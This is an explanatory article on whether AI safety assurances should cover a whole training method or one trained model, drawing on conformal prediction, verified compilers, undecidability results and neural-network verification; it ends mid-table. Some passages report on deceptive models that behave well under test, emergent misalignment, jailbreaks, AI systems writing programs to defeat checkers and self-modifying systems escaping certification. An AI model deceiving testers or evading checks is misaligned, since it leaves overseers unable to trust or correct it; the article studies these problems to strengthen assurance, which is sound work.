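# Should safety assurances cover every model a training method could produce, or only the one produced?

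## What is the difference between assuring a method and assuring a model?

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a system will not do unacceptable harm in its intended use. Engineers have long done this for bridges, brakes and aircraft, but machine learning complicates it because developers do not specify the finished system directly. They write a training method and run it on a large body of data to produce a model whose inner workings they mostly cannot read. If they ran the method again, they would get a somewhat different model. So a developer who says "this is safe" may be making a claim about the method, which covers every model it could produce, or only about the one model it did produce. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the other, so a regulator who asks for the wrong one can get a truthful answer that has little bearing on the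 decision.

### From a training method to a model

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights. They start at random values, and a program then feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs fall short of some objective, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

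The *training method* is the code, data recipe, objective and settings that the developer fixes in advance. Each execution of the method is a *training run*, which yields one model. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) draws the same distinction between a learning algorithm and the predictor it constructs, using the example of a program that looks for malaria parasites in red blood cells. If clinics everywhere will use one trained classifier, that classifier is what needs examining. How the results would change with other training data is a question about the learning algorithm.

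Training runs differ because training relies on chance. The *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In the language models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained for *PolyPythias*, the seed determined the starting weights and how the data was grouped into batches. Even runs with the same seed often produce different models, because graphics processors do not always carry out their arithmetic in the same order, and tiny rounding differences grow. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that rerunning a seed gave a model almost as different from the original as a new seed would have. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a study of world models, which learn to predict an environment so that an agent can plan in it, reports a starker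 case in which performance with the same seed collapsed on one graphics card and held up on another.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, who separate evaluating an algorithm from evaluating a model, put the relation in symbols:

f = A(D; ξ)

Here A is the method, D the sample of training data, ξ the random seed and f the resulting model. The models that A "could produce" are all the f that result from varying D and ξ, but how much to vary them is a choice. In statistical theory, the data sample usually changes from run to run, while a language-model developer may keep the same text and change only the seed, which gives a narrower class of models. A claim about "every model this method could produce" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what may vary.

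### The claims and their formulas

An *instance-level claim* is about one model that already exists. The usual measure is *model risk*, meaning how often or how badly that model fails on inputs from a stated distribution, such as the questions users actually ask.

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is a randomly drawn input, Y is the right response to it, ℓ measures how bad the model's output is, and E means "the average of". If ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, R(f) is the failure rate. The model stays fixed and only the inputs vary.

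A *class-level claim* concerns all the models a method could produce, or a stated share or average of them. It comes in three strengths, where r is a limit that someone has set on acceptable risk:

- **Every possible model is safe.** R(f) ≤ r for every data sample and every seed.
- **All but a small share are safe.** P(R(f) > r) ≤ δ. The left-hand side is the *dangerous-model probability*, the chance that one run yields a model whose risk exceeds the limit.
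- **Models are safe on average.** R(A) ≤ r, where the *method risk* R(A) = E[R(f)] is the average of model risk over the models the method could produce.

The claim that only a small share of models are dangerous must specify how risky a model has to be to count as dangerous and how often such models may occur. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, meaning that with confidence at least 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most ε. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, including data collection and training, the failure rate would stay within the limit in at least the stated share of repetitions. The paper considers this form more meaningful than an average when people train one model and then use it on many new cases, which is how most AI products work.

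### Every model, or every input?

"Safe in every case" can refer to every model a training method could produce or to every input a model could receive, and a claim can be universal over one but only statistical over the other. For example, a safety claim about a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision could cover every input but hold only statistically across the networks that training could produce.

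| | On every input | On inputs from a stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **This model** | A proof that this network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft | Tests indicating that this network gives bad advice in at most 1% of typical encounters |
| **Every model the method could produce** | A proof that training can only yield networks that never advise such a turn | A proof that every network from this method gives bad advice in at most 1% of typical encounters |
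| **All but a small share of models** | An argument that at most one run in 1,000 yields a network that ever advises such a turn | An argument that at most one run in 1,000 yields a network that exceeds 1% |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) includes among its aims the kind of proof in the top left cell, which would show that a system meets its safety specification on all inputs, relative to a model of how the world behaves. This is about as strong as an instance-level claim can be, but it doesn't establish what a second training run would produce.

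Some properties belong only to methods. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that an analysis would have come out nearly the same if any one person's data had been missing. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) stress that it is a property of the randomised procedure. It is defined by comparing the range of outputs the procedure might give with and without that person's data. A finished model is only one of those outputs, so nobody can establish differential privacy by inspecting its weights alone.

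The worst case over models is also harder to find than the worst case over inputs. Luo and Barber point out that an analyst who wants the largest loss over all possible inputs needs to train only one model and then study it. To find the largest loss that could result from adding one more example to the training data, the analyst would have to retrain for each possible example, and no finite number of runs covers them all. This comparison counts only training runs, and studying a large network on all its inputs may be infeasible for other reasons.

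### Two methods with the same average

Suppose that every model from method A fails on 1% of inputs. Under method B, one model in 100 fails on every input and the other 99 never fail. The method risks are equal:

R(A) = 0.01

R(B) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

If one model from each method handles a million inputs, the model from method A will almost certainly fail about 10,000 times. The model from method B has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing on every input.

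Which method has the lower dangerous-model probability also depends on the limit. At a limit of 0.5%, every model from method A is over the limit, so the dangerous-model probability is 1 for method A and 0.01 for method B. At a limit of 2%, it falls to 0 for method A and stays at 0.01 for method B. A society that can absorb a steady, low rate of errors but not a total breakdown should prefer method A.

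The two methods need different assurances. With method A, testing any one model on 300 random inputs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and what testers learn about that model's failure rate applies to every other model the method produces. Retraining won't help, because the next model will be just as bad. The developer has to change the method or put safeguards around the model to catch its errors.

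With method B, testing a model on a single input shows whether it is good or bad, and you can discard a bad one and run the method again. Assessing the method requires far more work, since you need about 300 training runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one bad model. If nobody checks each model before it is used, a system retrained every night with method B would fail at everything on three or four days a year.

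Method B's bad models are easy to catch only because they fail all the time. A model that fails in rare circumstances would probably pass a one-input check, and the wrong measure can miss even common failures. In the study of world models, five of eight runs of identical code collapsed, yet the validation loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts recorded data, kept improving throughout. A developer who watched only that loss would have had no warning. None of the same eight seeds collapsed on an easier task, so testing on that task alone would have made the method seem sound.

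Statisticians know method B's pattern as the worst case that an average guarantee allows. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) studies procedures that put an interval around a prediction and guarantee that the interval will miss the true value at most, say, 10% of the time. The guarantee averages over training sets as well as new cases, so a procedure satisfies it even if it always misses with one training set in ten and never misses with the others. Bian and Barber prove that two well-known procedures, full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, can come very close to this worst case when used with some learning algorithms.

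A simpler procedure, split conformal prediction, avoids the problem by setting aside part of the data to check the fitted model. If the target miss rate is 10% and the check uses 1,000 examples, the actual rate will exceed 13.9% for at most one training set in 20, according to a bound that Bian and Barber take from earlier work by Vovk. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) shows that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ also get a guarantee that holds for most training sets if changing a modest number of training examples barely changes the model's predictions. The more alike a method's models are, the better an average over them describes any one of them.

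### Which pattern do real methods follow?

On ordinary measures of ability, language-model training looks closer to method A. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 pre-training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found broadly consistent accuracy. The two exceptions were both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. But on individual test questions, models from different seeds agreed only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Chang and colleagues found something similar for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Models trained with the same recipe were vulnerable to noticeably different prompts. Two models can therefore have the same risk but fail on different inputs, so a list of one model's known failures is only a rough guide to another's.

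Models trained by the same method may differ less as they get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the word predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This is encouraging for reasoning from the method to the model, but the result is an average over text, and two models could match closely on average while differing on a rare input that matters.

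In AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, the variation that matters is in models' motives. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) ask whether properties such as a model's goal, or its "deceptiveness", would vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. They distinguish variation along a spectrum from variation between a few discrete clusters. If honest and deceptive models formed two clusters, and a given run could land in either, training would resemble method B, except that the bad models might behave well under test. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about how much real training runs vary in this way.

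### What follows from what

A universal class-level claim implies both of the weaker ones. If every model stays within the limit r, the dangerous-model probability is zero and the method risk is at most r. An average also implies something about shares, though not much. Because risk is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(R(f) > t) ≤ R(A) / t

for any level t above zero. With a method risk of 1%, at most one model in ten can have a risk above 10%, and at most one in 50 a risk above 50%. Method B fits within these bounds. Going the other way, if the dangerous-model probability is at most δ and total failure counts as a risk of 1, the method risk is at most r + δ, since the acceptable models contribute no more than r and the dangerous ones no more than δ.

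An assurance that every model a method produces is safe applies to a particular model only if that model came from the method and the assumptions behind the assurance held during its training run. If a company trains the finished model further on its own data, it has used a different method, and the original assurance no longer applies. The assumptions can also fail during training. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, points to research in which manipulating the order of the training batches was enough to void a training algorithm's guarantees, and concludes that the source of randomness needs its own assurance. A certificate for the trained model is less exposed to these problems, because a property proved for particular weights holds regardless of how they were produced.

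A probabilistic claim about a method's models does not establish whether any particular one is safe. Even if 99% are safe, the deployed model could be among the other 1%. The figure is a useful starting estimate, which evidence about the model can then change. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches nine in ten dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes has about a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If the test catches almost no dangerous models, the chance stays near one in 100, and the developer is relying on the method alone.

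Inference from a model back to its method is weaker still. One dangerous model refutes the claim that all are safe, but one safe model refutes only the claim, which few people make, that all are dangerous. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, show how easily a single run could mislead. They fine-tuned 12 open models on computer code with security holes, using two seeds for each, and looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with only one, so a tester who had tried just the other seed would have cleared the procedure. The difference between seeds was not always large. One of the three, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored about one point worse on a ten-point alignment scale with the seed that passed and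 about two points worse with the seed that failed.

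## Can checking each output give a guarantee about the whole method?

A class-level claim can come from checking each output instead of analysing the method. If a checker examines every output and blocks any it cannot show to be safe, then every output that gets through is safe, even if the method is unreliable. Computer scientists have developed this idea most fully for compilers, which translate the source code people write into the machine code processors run.

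Like a training method, a compiler is one procedure that produces many outputs, and people use the outputs. The worst compiler bugs silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one, so a team may prove that its source code is safe and then run machine code to which the proof doesn't apply.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* sets out three ways to prevent this. It describes CompCert, which compiles a large part of the C programming language and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

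All three approaches need a definition of "correct". Here S is the source program, C is the compiled code, and S ≈ C means that C preserves the meaning of S. Roughly, if S never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, C must behave the same to the outside world, with the same inputs and outputs in the same order. If S contains a mistake, C will contain it too.

A *verified compiler* comes with a proof about the compiler itself. Given a source program, the compiler Comp returns either an error or some code, written OK(C), and the proof establishes Leroy's condition (6):

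for all S and C: if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C

This is a universal class-level claim. One proof covers every program that anyone will ever compile.

*Translation validation* leaves the compiler unproved. A second program, the validator, compares S with C after each run and returns true only if it can establish that they match. That is instance-level evidence, and it's only as good as the validator, which may have bugs of its own. Leroy therefore asks for a proof of the validator, condition (7):

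for all S and C: if Validate(S, C) = true, then S ≈ C

*Proof-carrying code* moves the check to the recipient. The compiler returns the code with a proof that the code meets some specification, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. The recipient runs a proof checker and doesn't have to trust the sender or the compiler. The proof is only about the compiled code, so it's useful even to someone who never sees the source.

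Such a proof is usually called a *certificate*. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes one design, used in a compiler called Axon. Each time Axon optimises a program, it emits a certificate that lists facts that hold at each instruction, such as "this variable equals that expression", and matches steps of the new program to paths through the old one. The checker only has to confirm these facts and matches.

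### How a checker makes an untrusted compiler a verified one

Leroy combines an unproved compiler with a proved validator to build a new compiler, Comp′, which works as follows:

1. Run Comp on S. If it returns an error, return an error.
2. If it returns code C, run Validate(S, C).
3. If the result is true, return OK(C). Otherwise return an error.

Suppose Comp′ returns OK(C) for some program S. It can only do this in step 3, so Validate(S, C) was true, and S ≈ C by condition (7). This holds for any S and C, so Comp′ satisfies condition (6) and is therefore a verified compiler.

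The argument's only assumption about Comp is that it can't tamper with the validator. Comp could be full of bugs or written by an adversary, and this would affect only how often Comp′ succeeds. *DafnyCert* (2026), which certifies the strength of specifications in the programming language Dafny, relies on the same principle for certificates written by people or language models. A faulty producer may fail to supply a valid certificate, but it can't get an invalid one accepted.

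The same construction works in machine learning. Let A be a training method, and let A′ be the procedure that runs A, checks the resulting model and releases it only if it passes. If the checker accepts only safe models, every model that A′ can release is safe, even if nobody has shown anything about A. (If the check is a statistical test that occasionally passes an unsafe model, the guarantee is only statistical.) The guarantee doesn't extend to A, which might still produce dangerous models nine times out of ten. It also doesn't cover harm that a model does before the check is finished.

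A compiler's source program is also a complete statement of what the compiled code should do. A language model has no equivalent, so someone would have to write down the safety property and then find a way to prove that a neural network satisfies it.

### The price is refusals

No validator can settle in every case whether S ≈ C, so one that never accepts bad code must sometimes reject good code. Condition (6) allows this. Even a compiler that returns an error for every program satisfies it, because it never returns code that could be wrong. Leroy accepts that such a compiler counts as verified, "although useless", and leaves it to ordinary testing to check whether a compiler succeeds on the programs people care about.

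Anyone who relies on a checker therefore needs a proof that the models it accepts are safe and a measurement of how often it accepts one. A developer who never released anything could satisfy a rule that required only the proof. Such a rule could also leave developers under commercial pressure to loosen a checker that rejects most of their models.

The consequences of a refusal depend on when it happens. Before release, a refusal means a delay and another attempt, but when a system is already flying an aircraft, refusing to issue a command may itself cause an accident.

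### When is checking cheaper than proving?

Leroy recommends a validator where it is smaller and simpler than the code it checks. CompCert's standard example is register allocation. A processor has a small number of very fast storage slots, called registers, and a program may have far more variables. Two variables in use at the same time can't share a slot. The compiler draws a graph that links every such pair, then gives each variable a "colour" (a register or a place in slower memory) so that no two linked variables have the same colour.

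Finding a good colouring is hard, and the usual shortcuts are difficult to prove correct, but a program can easily check a colouring by confirming that the two ends of every link have different colours. CompCert therefore uses unproved code to find a colouring, passes the result to a small checker that has been proved correct, and aborts if the check fails.

Most of CompCert's 14 stages have direct proofs instead. When Leroy wrote, the whole development had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), and 76% of those lines were the correctness proof. The effort seems to have been worthwhile. *Verified compilation* (Yallop, 2025), a set of Cambridge lecture slides, quotes a 2011 study that used about six years of processor time to look for bugs in CompCert. The researchers found none in its middle stages, where every other compiler they tested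 had some.

*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) compares how long the two approaches take. Under Rinard's supervision, an AI coding agent wrote three optimisations for Axon twice, once with a proof of the optimisation and once with certificates for a proved checker to check. The simplest optimisation, which removes code that can never run, took 18 minutes with certificates and almost six hours with a proof. Across the three, proving took roughly 8 to 20 times as long. The ratio fell to about four once Rinard counted the work of improving the shared checker.

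It is less clear which approach runs faster. Checking a certificate took far longer than the optimisation, in one case about 100 times as long, which favours proof for simple optimisations that run often. But the agent had chosen slower algorithms for the proved versions because they were easier to reason about. On the benchmark that was slowest to compile, the proved version of one optimisation took nearly ten times as long as the unproved version and its check together. These results cover three simple optimisations in one small compiler, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

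Checking each output also helps when the method keeps changing. *A Layered Certifying Compiler Architecture* (Krijnen, Swierstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for Plinth, a language for programs that control assets on the Cardano blockchain. Plinth's compiler is under active development, and a proof about its code would need repair after each change. The paper instead specifies which changes to a program are legitimate at each stage of compilation, and leaves open how the compiler chooses among them. For example, one stage may replace a variable with its definition in some places, everywhere or nowhere. The developers can change how the compiler makes that choice without changing the specification.

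The Plinth checker can produce a certificate to ship with the finished program, or it can run inside the compiler and block the output if a check fails. The checker is incomplete, and its certificates label each stage as proved to preserve meaning, checked only against its specification, or unchecked. For a 260-line auction contract, the compiler produced 362 intermediate versions, and checking two kinds of stage took about 14 minutes, most of it spent reading in the files. Until every stage has a proved check, the Comp′ argument covers only part of the compilation from source to output.

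AI developers change their training methods at least as freely, so they would gain the same advantage from a checker that examines only the finished model.

Either way, people have to take some things on trust. Leroy's list for CompCert includes the formal definitions of the two languages, the unproved parts of the compiler, the tools that turn the proved code into a running program, and Coq itself. The definitions worried Leroy most, because even a flawless proof is of little use if the definitions are wrong. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes CompCert's use in control software for nuclear plants. Coq rechecks the proof each time anyone builds the compiler from source, and the engineers strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

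### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

Checkers have to refuse some good outputs because no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of this in 1953. His theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which are easy to settle.

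The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted, making the prediction wrong. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to harm. For any program T and input I, you can build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

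So no checker can handle all programs, always give an answer and never be wrong. Comp′ is consistent with this because it gives up on some good programs. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A program that prints one sentence and stops is clearly harmless, and CompCert is a large program with a proof.

We still cannot determine whether some individual programs are safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Running it for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

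Pérez-Acle also describes the size of the gap. Suppose a checker admits a program only on evidence that a machine can verify, and never admits an unsafe one. However long its rulebook is, it will fail to admit some safe program of about the same length as the rulebook. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that this obstacle came from programs built to defeat the checker and was not typical. An AI system might write such programs to get past a checker, but a sound checker would refuse them.

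### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. They define containment as a control procedure that stops a superintelligent program whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. They assume that such a program could simulate any other program and take input as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, whether it will do harm is undecidable, so containment is impossible.

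The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on its definition of containment, which requires the control procedure to permit every harmless action. A procedure that blocked all harmful actions and a few harmless ones would not meet this definition, though most people would call it containment. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist and conclude that the best case is a small but positive error rate, but they don't consider that every error could consist of blocking a harmless action.

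The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, made a different objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

This reply is incomplete, because a single fixed program can raise the same problem. If an AI agent will run any code a user supplies, with full access to the outside world, then no procedure can tell for every input whether harm will follow. CSER also argues, more convincingly, that engineers could design an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines. They could also let it simulate any program while preventing the simulated program from acting on the world, so that the AI could compute anything without being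 able to take every possible action.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building only systems whose properties can be proved. They would start with components proved to have a property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Their most concrete design is a filter in which a "judge" function checks each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept. This is close to Comp′, except that it returns a safe default instead of an error message and checks each answer as the model gives it instead of checking the whole model in advance.

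The filter works for any model that is certain to stop. With other models, the judge might wait forever. An ordinary neural network is certain to stop because it performs a fixed number of calculations. When the same network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent, stopping is no longer certain unless something such as a step counter forces it.

Melo and colleagues go too far when they suggest that halting makes other properties decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and gives a forbidden answer if T has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it's safe only if T never stops, so deciding whether it's safe would require solving the halting problem. For such properties to be decidable, inputs must also have a limited size, as they do in the paper's main example. Even then, a network with L bits of input has 2^L cases to check, which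 is infeasible unless L is small. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that decidability doesn't imply tractability or alignment, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

Computability theory can't settle the remaining disagreement. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only on restricted programs, and they think a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be unrestricted. Melo and colleagues think we should build the systems that can be formally verified, but they haven't built one or shown that any would be capable enough to be worth having.

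Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, granting that one fixed, finite system can in principle be checked but arguing that its safety certificate no longer holds if the system rewrites itself. A version of Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide in general whether a system will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

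The conclusion is too strong, for the same reason as before. Suppose the first version is safe, and the system can adopt a new version only after a proved checker has accepted it. Then every later version is safe too. Nobody has to predict which modifications will be safe, because the ones that fail the check never take effect. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement as a form of proof-carrying code and objects that the system must pause for each check and will lose some safe improvements. Those drawbacks are real and could be large. The arrangement also works only if the system cannot modify the checker.

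## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A checker that guards a training method needs a precisely stated property and a way to establish it for a given network. For small networks and simple properties, both exist. The usual theorem concerns one network f with fixed weights, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y:

for all x in X: f(x) is in Y

This is an instance-level claim that covers every input in X, including inputs nobody has tried. Often X is a small neighbourhood of a known input. For a network that recognises road signs, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ only slightly from those in one photograph of a stop sign, and Y might contain the outputs that rank "stop sign" highest. This property is called *local robustness*. X can also be a whole operating range, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

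Testing can't cover such a set. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3072 images to try.

### Bounding the output

Most verifiers rely on *bound propagation*, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

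y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y drives a motor and must never exceed 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest calculation goes as follows:

1. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 1.
2. Since −x is also between −1 and 1, h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. So y is between 0 and 2.

The real outputs always lie within the bounds, so an upper bound below 1.5 would have completed the proof. An upper bound of 2 neither proves nor disproves the claim. The output y never exceeds 1, but the bound is higher because the calculation treated the two neurons as if they could both be large at once.

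*Branching* recovers this fact by splitting the problem into cases. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. A verifier can bound each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a number. Over this range, h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1.

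Larger networks usually need both techniques. Each neuron of this kind can be either zero or active, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 neurons could in principle require checking 2^300 cases, though good bounds rule out most of them early.

### What can verifiers handle?

The best evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in 1,182.

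These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels within limits doesn't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
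| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Changing pixels within limits doesn't change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property tested on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on many properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain more kinds of operation that are hard to bound. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the designers of the transformer tasks removed those that a basic verifier could already solve. But they also simplified the transformers, which had only two or three layers and classified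 about 60% of images correctly.

Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This is limited evidence that ACT's proofs are sound, because the designers had excluded most tasks with known counterexamples and warn that the remaining tasks may not expose a verifier that "proves" false properties. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT gave ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

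Like other software, verifiers have bugs. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 tasks, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. As with compilers, the remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate that a smaller program can check. The organisers hope eventually to require one for every proof.

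A proof about a network's mathematics may also fail to hold for the software that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and rounding can change the outcome in a borderline case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that existing techniques for neural networks can't certify that the software is free of faults. It introduces 912 test problems that include the rounding, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

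Large language models are far beyond what these methods can handle. Bound propagation needs a lot of memory, and standard implementations must fit each network's weights and bounds on a single processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) try to remove this limit by spreading the work over several processors. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing formal verification isn't readily applicable to large language models, and instead bounds the probability of harmful output.

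*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that small changes to the numbers representing a text would not change the next word predicted by GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety multiplier of 1.5. Tests exposed some false certificates, and raising the multiplier to 2 eliminated them but reduced the share certified to 40%. Because the researchers chose the multiplier by testing, the result is not a proof. It also covers only the next word, and showing that this word stays the same does not show that the model's full answer is harmless.

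### Which guarantees hold for any weights?

Sometimes a network's structure guarantees a property whatever weights training finds. A proof about the structure then covers every model with that structure, so nobody has to analyse the finished model to establish the property.

One such structure limits *sensitivity*, meaning how much the output can change for a given change in the input. A developer can scale down any layer whose weights would increase the distance between two inputs. If no layer can increase distances, neither can the whole network, however many layers it has, so moving the input by a distance d changes each output score by at most d.

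This makes local robustness easy to prove. If "stop sign" leads the next label by 0.4, a change of size d can reduce that lead by at most 2d, so no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer. The limit on sensitivity holds for every model, but the lead depends on the particular model and photograph. Anyone can measure the lead by running the network once.

A network is *monotone* if its output never falls when a chosen input rises. If all the weights are zero or positive, and each neuron's output never falls as its input rises, then every layer is monotone and so is the network. This design would suit a model that predicts how worn a component is from its hours of use. Ordinary networks may not be monotone. Ladner and colleagues report counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties in an additional track of the 2026 competition, which used the ACAS Xu networks. The structure of those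 networks doesn't enforce monotonicity.

An output filter can enforce rules about actions. The network scores each possible action, the filter removes those forbidden in the current situation, and the system takes the highest-scoring action remaining. As long as at least one action is always allowed, the system never takes a forbidden one, for the same reason that a proved checker makes an unproved compiler safe to use.

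Unlike a proof about particular weights, these guarantees survive further training, as long as the structure stays in place.

These guarantees are limited to what the structure can express. Even a network that gives the same answer to every question has bounded sensitivity and is monotone in every input. A filter can block any bank transfer above £1,000, but it won't stop 100 transfers of £1,000 unless it also keeps a running total. No one knows how to write an exact rule against misleading a customer.

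Developers can train a second network to recognise such things, but the guarantee then depends on how reliable that network is. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes attempts to prove that harm-screening classifiers based on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B would flag everything in a region representing harmful text. The attempts produced counterexamples, even though classifiers of this kind had done well in ordinary tests. The counterexamples were points in the models' internal representations, so they may not correspond to text that anyone could write. The paper also certified the share of a modelled distribution of harmful text that each classifier would catch, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for a third classifier, based on BERT. A more cautious threshold raised the BERT figure to 100% but left Llama at 80%.

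### Can understanding a network shorten the proof?

Verifiers mostly treat a network as a long list of operations to bound. *Mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out, might make shorter proofs possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on a task small enough to check completely.

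Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a different random seed, to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. Their mechanism was simple. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied the number that received the most attention.

Each proof had two parts. One was a procedure C that calculates a number from a model's weights. The other was a mathematical argument, valid for any model M of this design, that

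C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

The inequality is a theorem about every model in the class, so it needs proving only once. The useful figure applies to a single model, so someone has to run C on each one. If a training run goes badly, the theorem still holds, but C gives a low number. C resembles a validator for compiled code that has been proved correct, except that it returns a guaranteed level of accuracy instead of a yes or no.

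The researchers wrote 102 versions of C, which used different amounts of insight into the mechanism. The table shows three of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 models:

| Method | Approximate arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
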